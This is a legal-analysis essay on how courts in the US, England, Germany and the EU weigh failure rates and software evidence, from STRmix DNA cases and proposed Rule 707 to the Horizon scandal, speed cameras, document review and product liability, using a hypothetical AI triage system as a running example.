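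*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) concerned a pistol that Michigan police found in the home of Daniel Gissantaner, whose felony conviction barred him from possessing one. The DNA on the gun came from three people, and the contributor said to be Gissantaner had supplied only about 7% of it. A program called STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1.

The trial judge excluded the result after hearing from two court-appointed experts, partly because of doubts about mixtures with so small a contribution. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It found that scientists could test STRmix and had done so, and that more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it. In one study of about 300,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed to a mixture, the software wrongly pointed toward inclusion about 1% of the time, usually with a low ratio. The developers had written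 many of the studies, but the court did not require peer-reviewed studies to have independent authors.

President Obama's council of science advisers concluded in 2016 that published studies supported using software to analyze three-person DNA mixtures only if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. It also wanted more studies by people unconnected with the developers. A later study collected 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories, but the developers took part in that one too. NIST's review, finished in 2024, found that laboratories had not published enough data for outsiders to judge how reliable their results were.

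The error study also could not confirm a ratio as high as 49 million. If the software's model is correct, the ratio averages 1 over people who did not contribute, so at most 1 in 49 million of them can have a ratio that high. But even if none of the 300,000 comparisons had produced such a ratio, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 1 in 100,000. Confirming 1 in 49 million by testing alone would take nearly 150 million independent comparisons without such an error. The court was relying on the model for what the testing could not confirm. That may be reasonable, because much of the model comes from well-tested genetics, but few AI systems have a comparable theory behind their outputs.

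New York courts have been stricter about who did the validation. In a 2016 murder case against Oral Hillary, a judge excluded STRmix results because the local laboratory had not validated the software for its own use. In *People v. Williams* (2020), the state's highest court considered a different program, which the New York City medical examiner's office had developed and used. It ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on general acceptance, because approval by people with a professional interest in the program was not enough.

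Under *Gissantaner*, a federal judge should not reject the triage developer's test merely because the developer ran it. The New York decisions suggest that the developer should also let outsiders examine the system and test it at the hospital that will use it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court went further and gave the defense access to the source code of another DNA program under a confidentiality order. For a neural network, running the system on new cases would be more informative than reading its code.

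### What proposed Rule 707 would require

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it may not cover AI output that a party offers through a witness who only ran the system. The federal committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 to close this gap. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), and then redrafted the rule.

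The May 2026 text, which Furman sets out, applies when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and Rule 702 would apply to a human giving the same evidence. The party must meet the same requirements of helpfulness, sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application, and must give the other side reasonable notice.

In its draft note, the committee says that proof such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error" could, in exceptional cases, replace an expert's explanation. It would have judges consider whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether the system has been validated in similar enough circumstances. Judges would also consider what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to the system.

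The committee says that when nobody can explain how a system works, a judge should in most cases find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert shows how developers trained the system and if, for example, validation studies establish a low error rate. This exception is sensible because a detailed explanation can be wrong, and a long record of correct results can be convincing without one. But the committee does not say how low the error rate must be. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may be low enough for comparing one suspect with one photograph, but it would produce about 100 false matches in a search of 100,000 photographs.

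Rule 707 covers AI output offered as evidence, so it would not normally apply to a statistician who presents the triage test. But a judge who applied the rule would have to decide when a test is good enough to show that an AI system is reliable, and later courts could use those decisions in cases where an AI system's own behavior is in dispute.

The draft could also apply directly if an AI model had graded the 3,000 cases. The count of misses would then be AI output, and a developer who offered it without an expert would have to show that the grader was reliable. The draft defines artificial intelligence to include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set, which seems broad enough to cover a grader.

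The note also separates reliability from authenticity. A party can certify in writing that a record came from a certain computer, but this does not show that the computer's conclusion was correct. The committee has a working draft of another rule, 901(c), for evidence that generative AI may have fabricated. If the triage patient claimed that the developer had used AI to forge a log, he would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was forged. The developer would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic. The first step could be hard, since the developer holds most of the relevant records. The committee is not rushing to adopt the rule, partly because few such disputes have come up. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed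 had faced one.

### Objections and delay

The US Justice Department considers Rule 707 unnecessary, arguing that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addresses speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagree. They told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also supports the rule because it would stop parties from using AI to avoid the scrutiny that human experts face, according to its *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*.

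The Washington Legal Foundation supports the proposed rule's aims but argues in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A party might read it as permission to replace an expert with a machine. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is convincing on the law, but an official procedure could still make the practice more common.

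Another criticism, from a witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), is that the link to Rule 702 would make judges translate the vocabulary of human experts into that of models and algorithms. The witness wanted standards written for machines instead. Such standards could require a stated failure rate, a population and a software version. The drawback is that the same output would have to meet different requirements depending on whether an expert presented it.

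Even if a court admits AI evidence, the other side may be unable to test it properly at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court rules, raises this problem in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The committee would let the opponent offer contrary studies or show that the system had given inconsistent answers, and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume a machine is right. These are weak substitutes for cross-examination when the evidence is a failure-rate bound, because the most damaging facts are often about how the developer chose the cases and counted the failures, and someone who was involved has to answer questions about them.

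If Jeffrey Bellin's criticism is right and the gap lies in what non-experts may tell a jury, the committee could adopt a narrower reform, amending the rules on ordinary witnesses without having to define artificial intelligence. But an amendment limited to witnesses would not cover output that a party offers with only a written certification.

The committee decided in May to consult technical and legal experts before publishing the revised text for another round of comments. It scheduled that discussion for a meeting in Boston on October 15, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). No vote on the rule has been reported, and a Law360 headline describes the judiciary as stuck in an "AI rulemaking rut". Before the meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until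 then, federal judges will have to rely on Rule 702 and their general powers.

### England, Canada and the civil-law countries

English criminal courts have their own list of reliability factors. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed a statutory test in 2011. The government declined to legislate, but the senior judiciary put much of the proposal into criminal practice directions in 2014. Judges consider the quality of the data, whether the expert explains how safe an inference is, and whether the opinion accounts for the margin of uncertainty in any measurement. They also consider whether the expert followed established practice and had complete information.

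A failure-rate bound accounts for uncertainty more directly than a bare error rate because it allows for the size of the sample. In English civil trials, a judge nearly always decides the facts without a jury. The court controls which experts the parties may call and can require them to share one. If the patient sued in London, the weaknesses of the developer's test would therefore mostly affect how much weight the judge gave it.

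In 2000, the Supreme Court of Canada adopted factors like those in *Daubert* for novel science. Wilbur reports on draft rules for AI-generated evidence in Ontario, but these are for civil cases, so they will not settle how a criminal court should treat a facial recognition match.

Courts in Germany, France and many other civil-law countries follow the principle of free evaluation of evidence. They usually hold no separate hearing on whether an expert's method is reliable enough to be admitted. Professional judges consider all the evidence and, in Germany, must give written reasons for what they find convincing. The court normally appoints the expert, so the two sides do not each start with their own.

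Courts that evaluate evidence freely can still apply strict standards to it. In 1998, 75 years after *Frye*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice called the lie detector a completely unsuitable form of evidence. The following year, it required psychologists assessing a witness's truthfulness to start by assuming that the statement is untrue and to test that assumption against the evidence.

In a German triage case, the developer's certificate would probably enter the file without a pretrial dispute over whether to admit it. An expert appointed by the court, and chosen by neither side, could then ask for the test records or run the system on new patients' data. The judges would have to explain in writing why they accepted or rejected the result.

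## Machines and samples that the law already trusts

For many machines and some random samples, a general rule settles in advance how far a court or agency may rely on the result, so courts do not hold a reliability hearing every time someone offers a till receipt or speed-camera photograph as evidence. Such rules work fairly well for speed cameras, document searches and audits of Medicare, the US health program for older people. England had a much looser rule for computers when its courts convicted hundreds of innocent people using figures from a faulty accounting system.

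### England's presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in an English criminal trial to show that the computer had been "operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show that there was no reasonable ground to think improper use had made it inaccurate. Proving this became difficult as the volume of computer evidence grew, according to Counsel's *the presumption that computers are reliable*. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

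In principle, a defendant can easily rebut the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that once someone shows the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it worked. The Law Commission expected courts not to convict a defendant who had no way to challenge a system. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, trace the presumption to an older rule that presumes mechanical instruments work properly unless someone shows otherwise. They object that a software defect can stay hidden until particular conditions trigger it.

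Horizon, an accounting system Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, sometimes showed money missing from branches where nobody had taken any. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local branches, in cases involving Horizon data. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that defects in the software could cause unexplained discrepancies. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the others by statute in 2024.

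Commentators disagree about how much the presumption contributed. Lawal and colleagues think most of the prosecutions would have failed if the Post Office had had to prove that Horizon was reliable. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Section 69 might not have stopped the prosecutions. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working properly, and a Post Office manager could have said the same about Horizon in good faith.

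The Post Office's silence probably did more damage. In 2010, Fujitsu and the Post Office knew of a bug that had produced wrong figures at about 60 branches, but the jury that convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra that year never heard about it. The Court of Appeal later called such prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court" because of the failures to investigate and disclose.

Even a system with few errors can produce many false accusations. Suppose that each month theft causes a shortfall at 1 branch in 1,000, and software errors cause false shortfalls at the same rate. Leaving honest mistakes aside, software errors then account for half of all shortfalls. For theft to account for 95% of them, the software's error rate would have to be about 1 in 19,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 57,000 monthly accounts without finding a false shortfall.

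### Attempts at reform

The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts, fraud alerts and automated reports from hospital handheld devices. The reform would not cover text messages, photographs or breathalyser readouts. The call closed that April, and the ministry promised a summary of the responses "in due course".

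Some members of the House of Lords wanted to move faster. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). By the next debate, on March 10, she had replaced this proposal with a more flexible test. Courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this amendment too, after talks with the minister. Parallel Parliament reports that Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

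That has not happened so far. The bill is now an Act, and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on October 5, does not deal with computer evidence. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force. New rules would also have to address how a defendant can challenge a system without proper access to it, a question Baroness Kidron raised in the March debate, according to Parallel Parliament's record.

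The Post Office has been opposing an appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting system that ran on floppy disks. In June, Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

Lawal and colleagues, who work on a research project about AI in criminal justice called PROBabLE Futures, propose three tiers of scrutiny:

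- For complex probabilistic systems, such as facial recognition and risk-assessment models, prosecutors would have to disclose the sources of the training data, error rates for different demographic groups and peer-reviewed validation studies. Independent accreditation and expert testimony would support these.
- For semi-automated tools, such as software that flags drivers who may be holding a phone, courts would presume reliability once the prosecutor showed that the police had followed the manufacturer's protocols. The defendant could answer with other data, as one driver did when he used GPS records to rebut a camera reading of 72 mph in a 50 mph zone.
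- For regulated devices that follow fixed rules, such as breathalysers, a calibration certificate would be enough, but the defense could demand maintenance records and arrange independent tests.

Horizon does not fit neatly into any tier. It followed fixed rules, so it was not a probabilistic AI system, but no regulator had approved it. DNA mixture analysis is in the middle tier, although programs such as STRmix are complex probabilistic models. It might be better to sort systems by whether anyone independent has measured how often they are wrong.

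Lawal and colleagues would also make prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that software evidence is reliable. Criminal courts normally apply that standard to the elements of the offense, not to each piece of evidence. A tool with a known error rate of 1% might fail this test, even though a jury could safely combine its result with other evidence.

### Speed cameras and the deducted tolerance

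In the Lords debate, Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister on how other countries treat computer evidence. According to the letter, German systems must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output. Germany's law on speed cameras is a well-developed example.

The national metrology institute first tests a camera's design against reference measurements. Officials then calibrate and seal each device, and recalibrate it at fixed intervals. The police must set the camera up as the instructions prescribe. If they do, courts treat the reading as the product of a "standardized measurement procedure". The Federal Court of Justice introduced this doctrine in 1993 and later defined such a procedure as one whose conditions and steps are so fixed that the same circumstances should produce the same result.

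The judge then needs to state only which method the police used and what tolerance they deducted. For most cameras, the deduction is 3 km/h for readings up to 100 km/h and 3% for higher ones. A reading of 53 km/h therefore counts as 50, which is no offense in a 50 km/h zone, and a reading of 200 counts as 194. Anyone who disputes a reading has to point to a specific sign of error, such as a broken seal.

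English law makes a similar allowance in breath tests. The driver gives two samples and the court uses the lower one. The limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 milliliters of breath, but the police do not normally prosecute anyone below 40. Lawal and colleagues suggest that the British approval system for speed cameras, which gives the defense access to test records, could be a model for other critical software.

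The tolerance limits how far a reading may be from the true speed, whereas a bound on a failure rate limits how often a device fails. A laboratory can check the tolerance by driving a car past the camera at a known speed. The triage developer has no such reference, because doctors may learn only days later whether a patient had an emergency. If the triage system produced a risk score, the hospital could build in a comparable margin. For example, if it wanted a doctor to see everyone with at least a 5% risk of an emergency, it could send for one whenever the score reached 3%. But the developer would need evidence that the scores are rarely too low by more than two percentage points.

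Approved cameras can still be wrong, and German drivers have gone to court for the data they would need to prove it. In 2019, the constitutional court of the state of Saarland rejected readings from a camera that did not store its raw data, because the driver could not have the readings checked. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that drivers may in principle see relevant records that are not in the court file. In 2023, however, it turned down complaints from drivers who argued that cameras must create and keep raw data.

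Independent experts found that the Leivtec XV3, an approved speed camera, could overstate speeds by more than the tolerance in certain conditions. The approval tests had not covered those conditions. In 2021, the manufacturer asked the police to stop using the camera, and several courts stopped treating its readings as standardized measurements.

### Searching millions of documents

In American civil litigation, each side must hand over relevant documents, and a large company may have millions to search. Many lawyers use machine learning software, which learns from documents they have labeled by hand to pick out others that are likely to be relevant. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives the two usual measures of success. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant.

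Nobody can calculate recall without knowing how many relevant documents the search missed, so lawyers estimate it from a random sample of the discarded ones. Suppose a search of a million documents selects 40,000, of which 16,000 turn out to be relevant. The lawyers read 2,400 of the 960,000 discarded documents and find 12 relevant ones, or 0.5%. That suggests about 4,800 in the whole discarded set:

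recall ≈ 16,000 / (16,000 + 4,800) ≈ 77%

Because the sample is small, a cautious opponent would use the 95% upper bound on the share of missed documents, which is about 0.8%. Recall could then be as low as 67%. The 0.5% figure can also be misleading by itself. If the search had found only 1,200 relevant documents and missed the same 4,800, its recall would be 20%.

The first court decision to approve such a search was *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex-discrimination case with about 3 million emails. Under the plan that Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck accepted, the defendant would label a random sample of 2,399 documents, train the software over several rounds, and then check 2,399 of the documents the software had rejected. The plaintiffs would see the non-privileged training documents, including irrelevant ones. When the plaintiffs objected that the method had not met Rule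 702, Peck replied that the rule governs evidence at trial, not the search for documents.

Peck compared the software with the realistic alternative, which was people reading every document. In a 2011 study he relied on, searches with machine learning found about 77% of the relevant documents on average, while human readers found about 59%. The plan's final check was still fairly weak. Even if none of the 2,399 rejected documents it sampled had been relevant, up to about 3,700 relevant emails could have remained among nearly 3 million, at 95% confidence.

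In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck called it now "black letter law" that courts will let a party search this way if it wants to. He left open how much of its training set a party must reveal, but noted that an opponent could get similar assurance from an estimate of recall and a sample of the rejected documents. He also warned against setting a higher standard for software than for keyword searches or human readers, because parties would then avoid the better method.

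A 2018 order in a price-fixing case about chicken required a more careful check. A lawyer who knew the subject would review 500 documents that the search had marked relevant, 500 that human reviewers had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded without human review. The lawyer would not know which group each document came from. The order described recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate search, though not proof of one.

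A triage system with 80% recall would miss one emergency in five. Courts accept 80% recall in document searches because the law requires a reasonable search, not a complete one, and because human readers often do worse. The same sampling method could test the triage system, but the acceptable recall would have to be much higher.

Many lawyers now use language models for these searches. They describe in words what makes a document relevant, and the model applies the description to every document. Recall depends only on which documents the model selects, so the same sampling can estimate it. But lawyers often revise the description after seeing the model's mistakes. If they do, or if the model changes during the search, they need a fresh sample for the final estimate.

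These methods do not extend easily to text that a model writes. Williams points out that a document search covers a closed collection, while a generated brief is a single piece of writing and not a sample from anything. But researchers can measure how often a tool makes mistakes over many tasks, so Williams goes too far in concluding that statistical methods do not apply. Williams cites one such measurement, which found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Still, a general error rate cannot show whether a particular brief leaves out an important precedent, and neither can reading the brief.

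### Medicare's lower limit

Medicare auditors can review only a small share of the claims that doctors and hospitals submit. They can examine a random sample of a provider's claims and extrapolate the result to the rest, but Congress allows this only when the provider has a sustained or high level of payment error, or when attempts to educate the provider have failed. Medicare's manual for auditors counts an error rate of 50% or more as high.

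The government usually demands less than its best estimate. Its standard figure is the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval. Suppose the sampled claims were overpaid by $50 on average, with a standard error of $10, and the provider submitted 10,000 claims. The lower limit is 1.28 standard errors below the average:

10,000 × ($50 − 1.28 × $10) = $372,000

The best estimate is $500,000, so the provider keeps $128,000 that it probably owes. If the auditors took a sample four times as large, the standard error would fall to about $5 and the demand would rise to about $436,000. The government therefore bears the cost of an imprecise estimate and can reduce that cost by reviewing more claims.

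The formula relies on a normal curve, which can fail in extreme cases. Suppose the auditors sample 30 claims of $50 each and find that none should have been paid. The standard error is then zero, and the formula sets the repayment at the full $500,000. An exact binomial calculation at 90% confidence shows only that at least 92.6% of all the claims were improper, which would justify about $463,000. A provider's expert could raise this objection without disputing any of the 30 decisions.

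Providers can appeal the auditors' decision on each sampled claim and the sampling itself. The auditors have to keep enough records for someone else to recreate the sample. But once they have drawn it properly, the provider has the burden of showing that it is invalid.

The same approach would determine which end of a range a court should use in the triage case. If the system missed 3 emergencies in 3,000 patients, a developer trying to show that it is safe should use the upper 95% bound on the miss rate, 0.26%. A patient using the same test to show that the system is dangerous should use the lower bound, about 0.03%.

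### Averages in place of missing records

In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the US Supreme Court considered when a sample can establish facts about individuals. More than 3,000 workers at a pork plant in Iowa claimed overtime for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which Tyson had not recorded. One expert for the workers analyzed 744 video recordings and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in the cutting departments and just over 21 in the slaughtering department. Another expert added these averages to each worker's recorded hours to calculate who had worked overtime.

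The jury awarded about $2.9 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to two. It reasoned that each worker could have relied on the same averages in a separate lawsuit, because Tyson had failed to keep the records that wage law requires. A sample in a class action has to be good enough to support a reasonable finding about each member of the group, and the Court declined to say that samples are always or never acceptable. The dissenters objected that the times varied widely from worker to worker.

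If the hospital had kept no logs, the triage patient might similarly ask the jury to use the system's average miss rate for patients with chest pain, since the lack of better evidence was not his fault. But the Court relied on a rule specific to wage claims, which it had laid down in 1946, and workers who put on the same gear are more alike than patients with chest pain. A 5% miss rate also can't approximate what happened to a single patient the way an average of 18 minutes may approximate the time most workers spent, because the system either missed that patient or did not.

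### What Horizon lacked

In the arrangements that work, someone fixes the method before knowing the result. The German camera has an approved design and a set tolerance, the Medicare manual states the usual confidence level, and the parties in *Da Silva Moore* had a plan for checking the rejected emails. The Post Office had no agreed test for deciding whether a shortfall was real, and it sometimes prosecuted without obtaining the detailed transaction records that Fujitsu held.

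The checks also cover the specific machine or population at issue. Officials calibrate each camera, and Medicare auditors draw their sample from the provider's own claims. The Post Office relied on Horizon's general reputation rather than on evidence of how it had behaved at the branch in question. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years, so the accounts might contain changes the subpostmaster had not made.

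Authorities subtract measurement error in favor of drivers and Medicare providers before acting against them. The Post Office made no such deduction when it treated unexplained shortfalls as debts and pressed subpostmasters to repay them, even though their contracts made them liable only for losses caused by their own carelessness or error.

Access to the system would probably have helped the subpostmasters most. A fixed method and a deducted tolerance offer little protection against a fault that nobody has looked for, as the Leivtec camera showed. German drivers could hire experts to test the same model of camera, but a single subpostmaster had no way to test Horizon. Experts for the subpostmasters could examine the system thoroughly only in *Bates*, where 555 claimants sued together and legal costs took most of their £57.75 million settlement.

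## Product defects and reasonable care

Even if both sides agree on how often the triage system fails, a court still has to decide whether the developer must pay for the patient's injury. The patient can sue in two main ways. In a negligence claim, he has to show that the developer did not take reasonable care, and the failure rate helps to show which precautions were worth taking. In a product liability claim, he can win even if the developer was careful, but he has to show that the system was defective. The failure rate is evidence of how safe the system was.

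American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed if they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas the app expressed.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

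B < P × L

Suppose the triage system misses an emergency in 1 patient in 1,000, and a miss causes an average loss of $200,000:

0.001 × $200,000 = $200 per patient

If the developer could add a check that costs $50 per patient and catches half of the misses, reasonable care would require it, because it would prevent $100 of the $200 loss per patient. If the same check cost $150, reasonable care would not require it, even though $150 is less than the full $200, because only the loss that the check prevents counts. Adding the $50 check a second time would prevent only another $50 of loss, so it would break even.

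The developer's certificate puts an upper bound on P but does not give its value. The $50 check is worth its cost only if the true miss rate is above 1 in 2,000. A test of 3,000 patients with no misses gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, so the true rate could be on either side of that threshold. The patient has the burden of proof and cannot treat the upper bound as the actual rate. If the test had recorded 3 misses, he could argue that the best estimate was 1 in 1,000. A system with a rate of 1 in 2,000 would produce at least that many misses about 19% of the time, so a scientist would not reject that rate at the usual 5% level. But a civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, and 3 misses might meet that standard.

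Juries rarely hear the formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors may object to putting any monetary value on an injury.

### Two tests of a defective design

American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, from defective designs and inadequate warnings. Every copy of the triage software is the same, so the patient will probably challenge its design. Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective.

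The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. Many states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which makes the test similar to the Hand formula. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect.

A low average failure rate may satisfy the risk-utility test but not the consumer-expectations test. Suppose nurses miss 3 emergencies per 1,000 patients, the system misses 1, and nobody can build a better system at a reasonable price. The benefits of the design outweigh its risks. But if the system ranked a man with crushing chest pain as non-urgent, it made a mistake that no patient would expect, despite its better average. Conversely, if a notice in the waiting room warned patients that the system misses 1 emergency per 1,000, they might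 expect that rate, yet the design could fail the risk-utility test because the $50 check was available.

California uses both tests. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. An upper bound on the failure rate is most useful to a developer here, because the developer has the burden of proof. *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer-expectation test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Few patients know how software should rank unusual symptoms, so a judge might allow that test only for a glaring mistake.

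### Pacemakers with a high failure rate

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU Court of Justice decided that a high failure rate in a group of products can make every product in the group defective. A manufacturer had found that the seal in some of its pacemakers could degrade, and that a magnetic switch could impair some of its defibrillators. It recommended that doctors consider replacing the pacemakers. Two German health insurers paid for replacement operations and sued to recover the cost. Nobody could examine the removed devices because the hospitals had destroyed them as medical waste.

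The German court had found that the pacemakers were 17 to 20 times as likely to fail as normal ones, according to In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety*. On that basis, the EU court held that a court may treat any device in a group with a potential defect as defective, without proof that the individual device was faulty, because patients who depend on such devices are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety. If 1 in 10,000 normal pacemakers failed, for example, up to 1 in 500 in this group would fail. A court could treat all of them as defective even though at least 499 out of 500 would work properly.

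Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, reads it as covering only products with unusual functions and an abnormally high potential for damage, used by vulnerable people. The law firm Hunton objects that the court's broad language seems to cover all products. Bergkamp (2015), in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test*, suggests that the test may be defective. The court did not say how high a failure rate has to be, and a rate 20 times normal can still be very low.

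A triage system might qualify even on West's reading, since it serves people who may be close to death. But proving that a system misses emergencies at several times the normal rate takes a lot of data. Suppose comparable systems miss 1 emergency in 10,000 patients and this one missed 3 in a test of 3,000. The best estimate of its miss rate is ten times the normal rate, but the 95% lower bound is less than three times the normal rate.

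The insurers also had less to prove than the patient would. The injury in their case was the replacement operation, which the risk itself made necessary. The patient would also have to prove that the defect caused his heart damage.

### Hip implants with disputed statistics

The UK Supreme Court's *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd* (2022) concerned a metal-on-metal hip that John Hastings received in 2009 and that needed further surgery in 2012. The parties agreed that the hip was defective if it was worse than the non-metal-on-metal alternatives available at the time. The main measure was the revision rate, the share of patients who needed a second operation. Under national guidance, the best hips had a revision rate of 10% or less after ten years. A product met this benchmark if the 95% confidence interval for its rate included 10%.

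The ten-year revision rate in the national joint registry was 23.2%, with an interval from 18.4% to 28.9%, which looked bad for the manufacturers. But their statistician, Robert Platt, found that two surgeons had unusually poor results. One had to revise 10 of 18 implants and the other 25 of 77. Without their patients, the rate fell to 14.3%, with an interval from 9.8% to 20.7% that just included the benchmark.

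Patients with this hip were also more often young, active and male than other hip patients, which probably raised the revision rate for reasons unrelated to the implant. Publicity about metal hips had made surgeons quicker to operate again. Hastings accepted Platt's evidence and called no statistician of his own. He relied on surgeons' concerns, the withdrawal of the product and official safety alerts. The court ruled against him, finding that the concerns were about metal hips in general, that the manufacturers had withdrawn this one for commercial reasons, and that the alerts were based on the same registry figures.

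The benchmark rule alone would have been a poor reason to reject his claim. It passes a product unless the data nearly rule out an acceptable rate, so a product with few users passes more easily. After the adjustment for the two surgeons, 10% was at the very edge of the interval. Someone with no other information would have thought a rate above 10% much more likely than not, and the civil standard requires only that it be more likely than not. The trial judge noted that some of Platt's objections might reflect a scientific standard of proof rather than the legal one. His better reason was that the patients differed from those in the comparison, because a larger sample would not have corrected that.

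*Hastings* is compatible with *Boston Scientific*. In *Boston Scientific*, the German court had already accepted the pacemakers' high failure rate, so the EU judges only had to decide what followed from it, whereas Hastings never proved his rate. Hausfeld's *The first Supreme Court product liability decision* advises claimants to avoid relying on epidemiological evidence to prove a defect where they can. A patient injured by an AI system may be able to follow that advice by using logs. If he does rely on a failure rate, the developer will probably look for outliers of its own, such as a hospital where nurses often entered the wrong pulse.

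The court also judges a product's safety against what people were entitled to expect when the manufacturer supplied it, but may use everything learned since then about how safe the product was. A triage system's record after the sale could therefore help either side.

### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law behind both cases. It expressly treats software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A correction in May 2026 changed its starting point, and it now covers products that reach the market or enter service on or after December 9, 2026.

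A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the needs of the intended users and how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A triage system arguably has that purpose, so a missed emergency would be evidence of a defect even if misses were rare.

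The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several presumptions make this easier:

- A court presumes a defect if the developer does not disclose relevant evidence after the patient has presented a plausible claim, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
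- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the patient shows that what he alleges is likely.

The developer can rebut each of these presumptions, but together they could make a failure rate much stronger evidence. If a court followed *Boston Scientific* and found the triage system defective because it missed too many emergencies, the court could then presume that the defect caused the heart damage, because delayed treatment typically does such harm. To rebut that presumption, the developer would need evidence about this patient, most obviously from the log. The directive's preamble preserves the group approach for products such as life-sustaining medical devices, but only if another product in the series has already been proven defective.

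The presumption for difficult cases will matter more in some countries than in others. German civil judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, so requiring a claimant to show only that it is likely eases the burden substantially. In Ireland, the civil standard is already "more likely than not", so the presumption adds little unless "likely" means a lower probability than that.

The directive also has a state-of-the-art defense. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in its control. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If the system missed 1 emergency in 200 among diabetic men over 60, a test on about 600 such emergencies would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, so the developer could hardly call the defect undiscoverable. A certificate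 may weaken the defense. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case about blood infected with hepatitis C, the judge held that a producer who knows of a risk cannot use the defense merely because no test can identify the infected bags. A developer who certifies a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 likewise knows there may be misses, though perhaps not what causes them.

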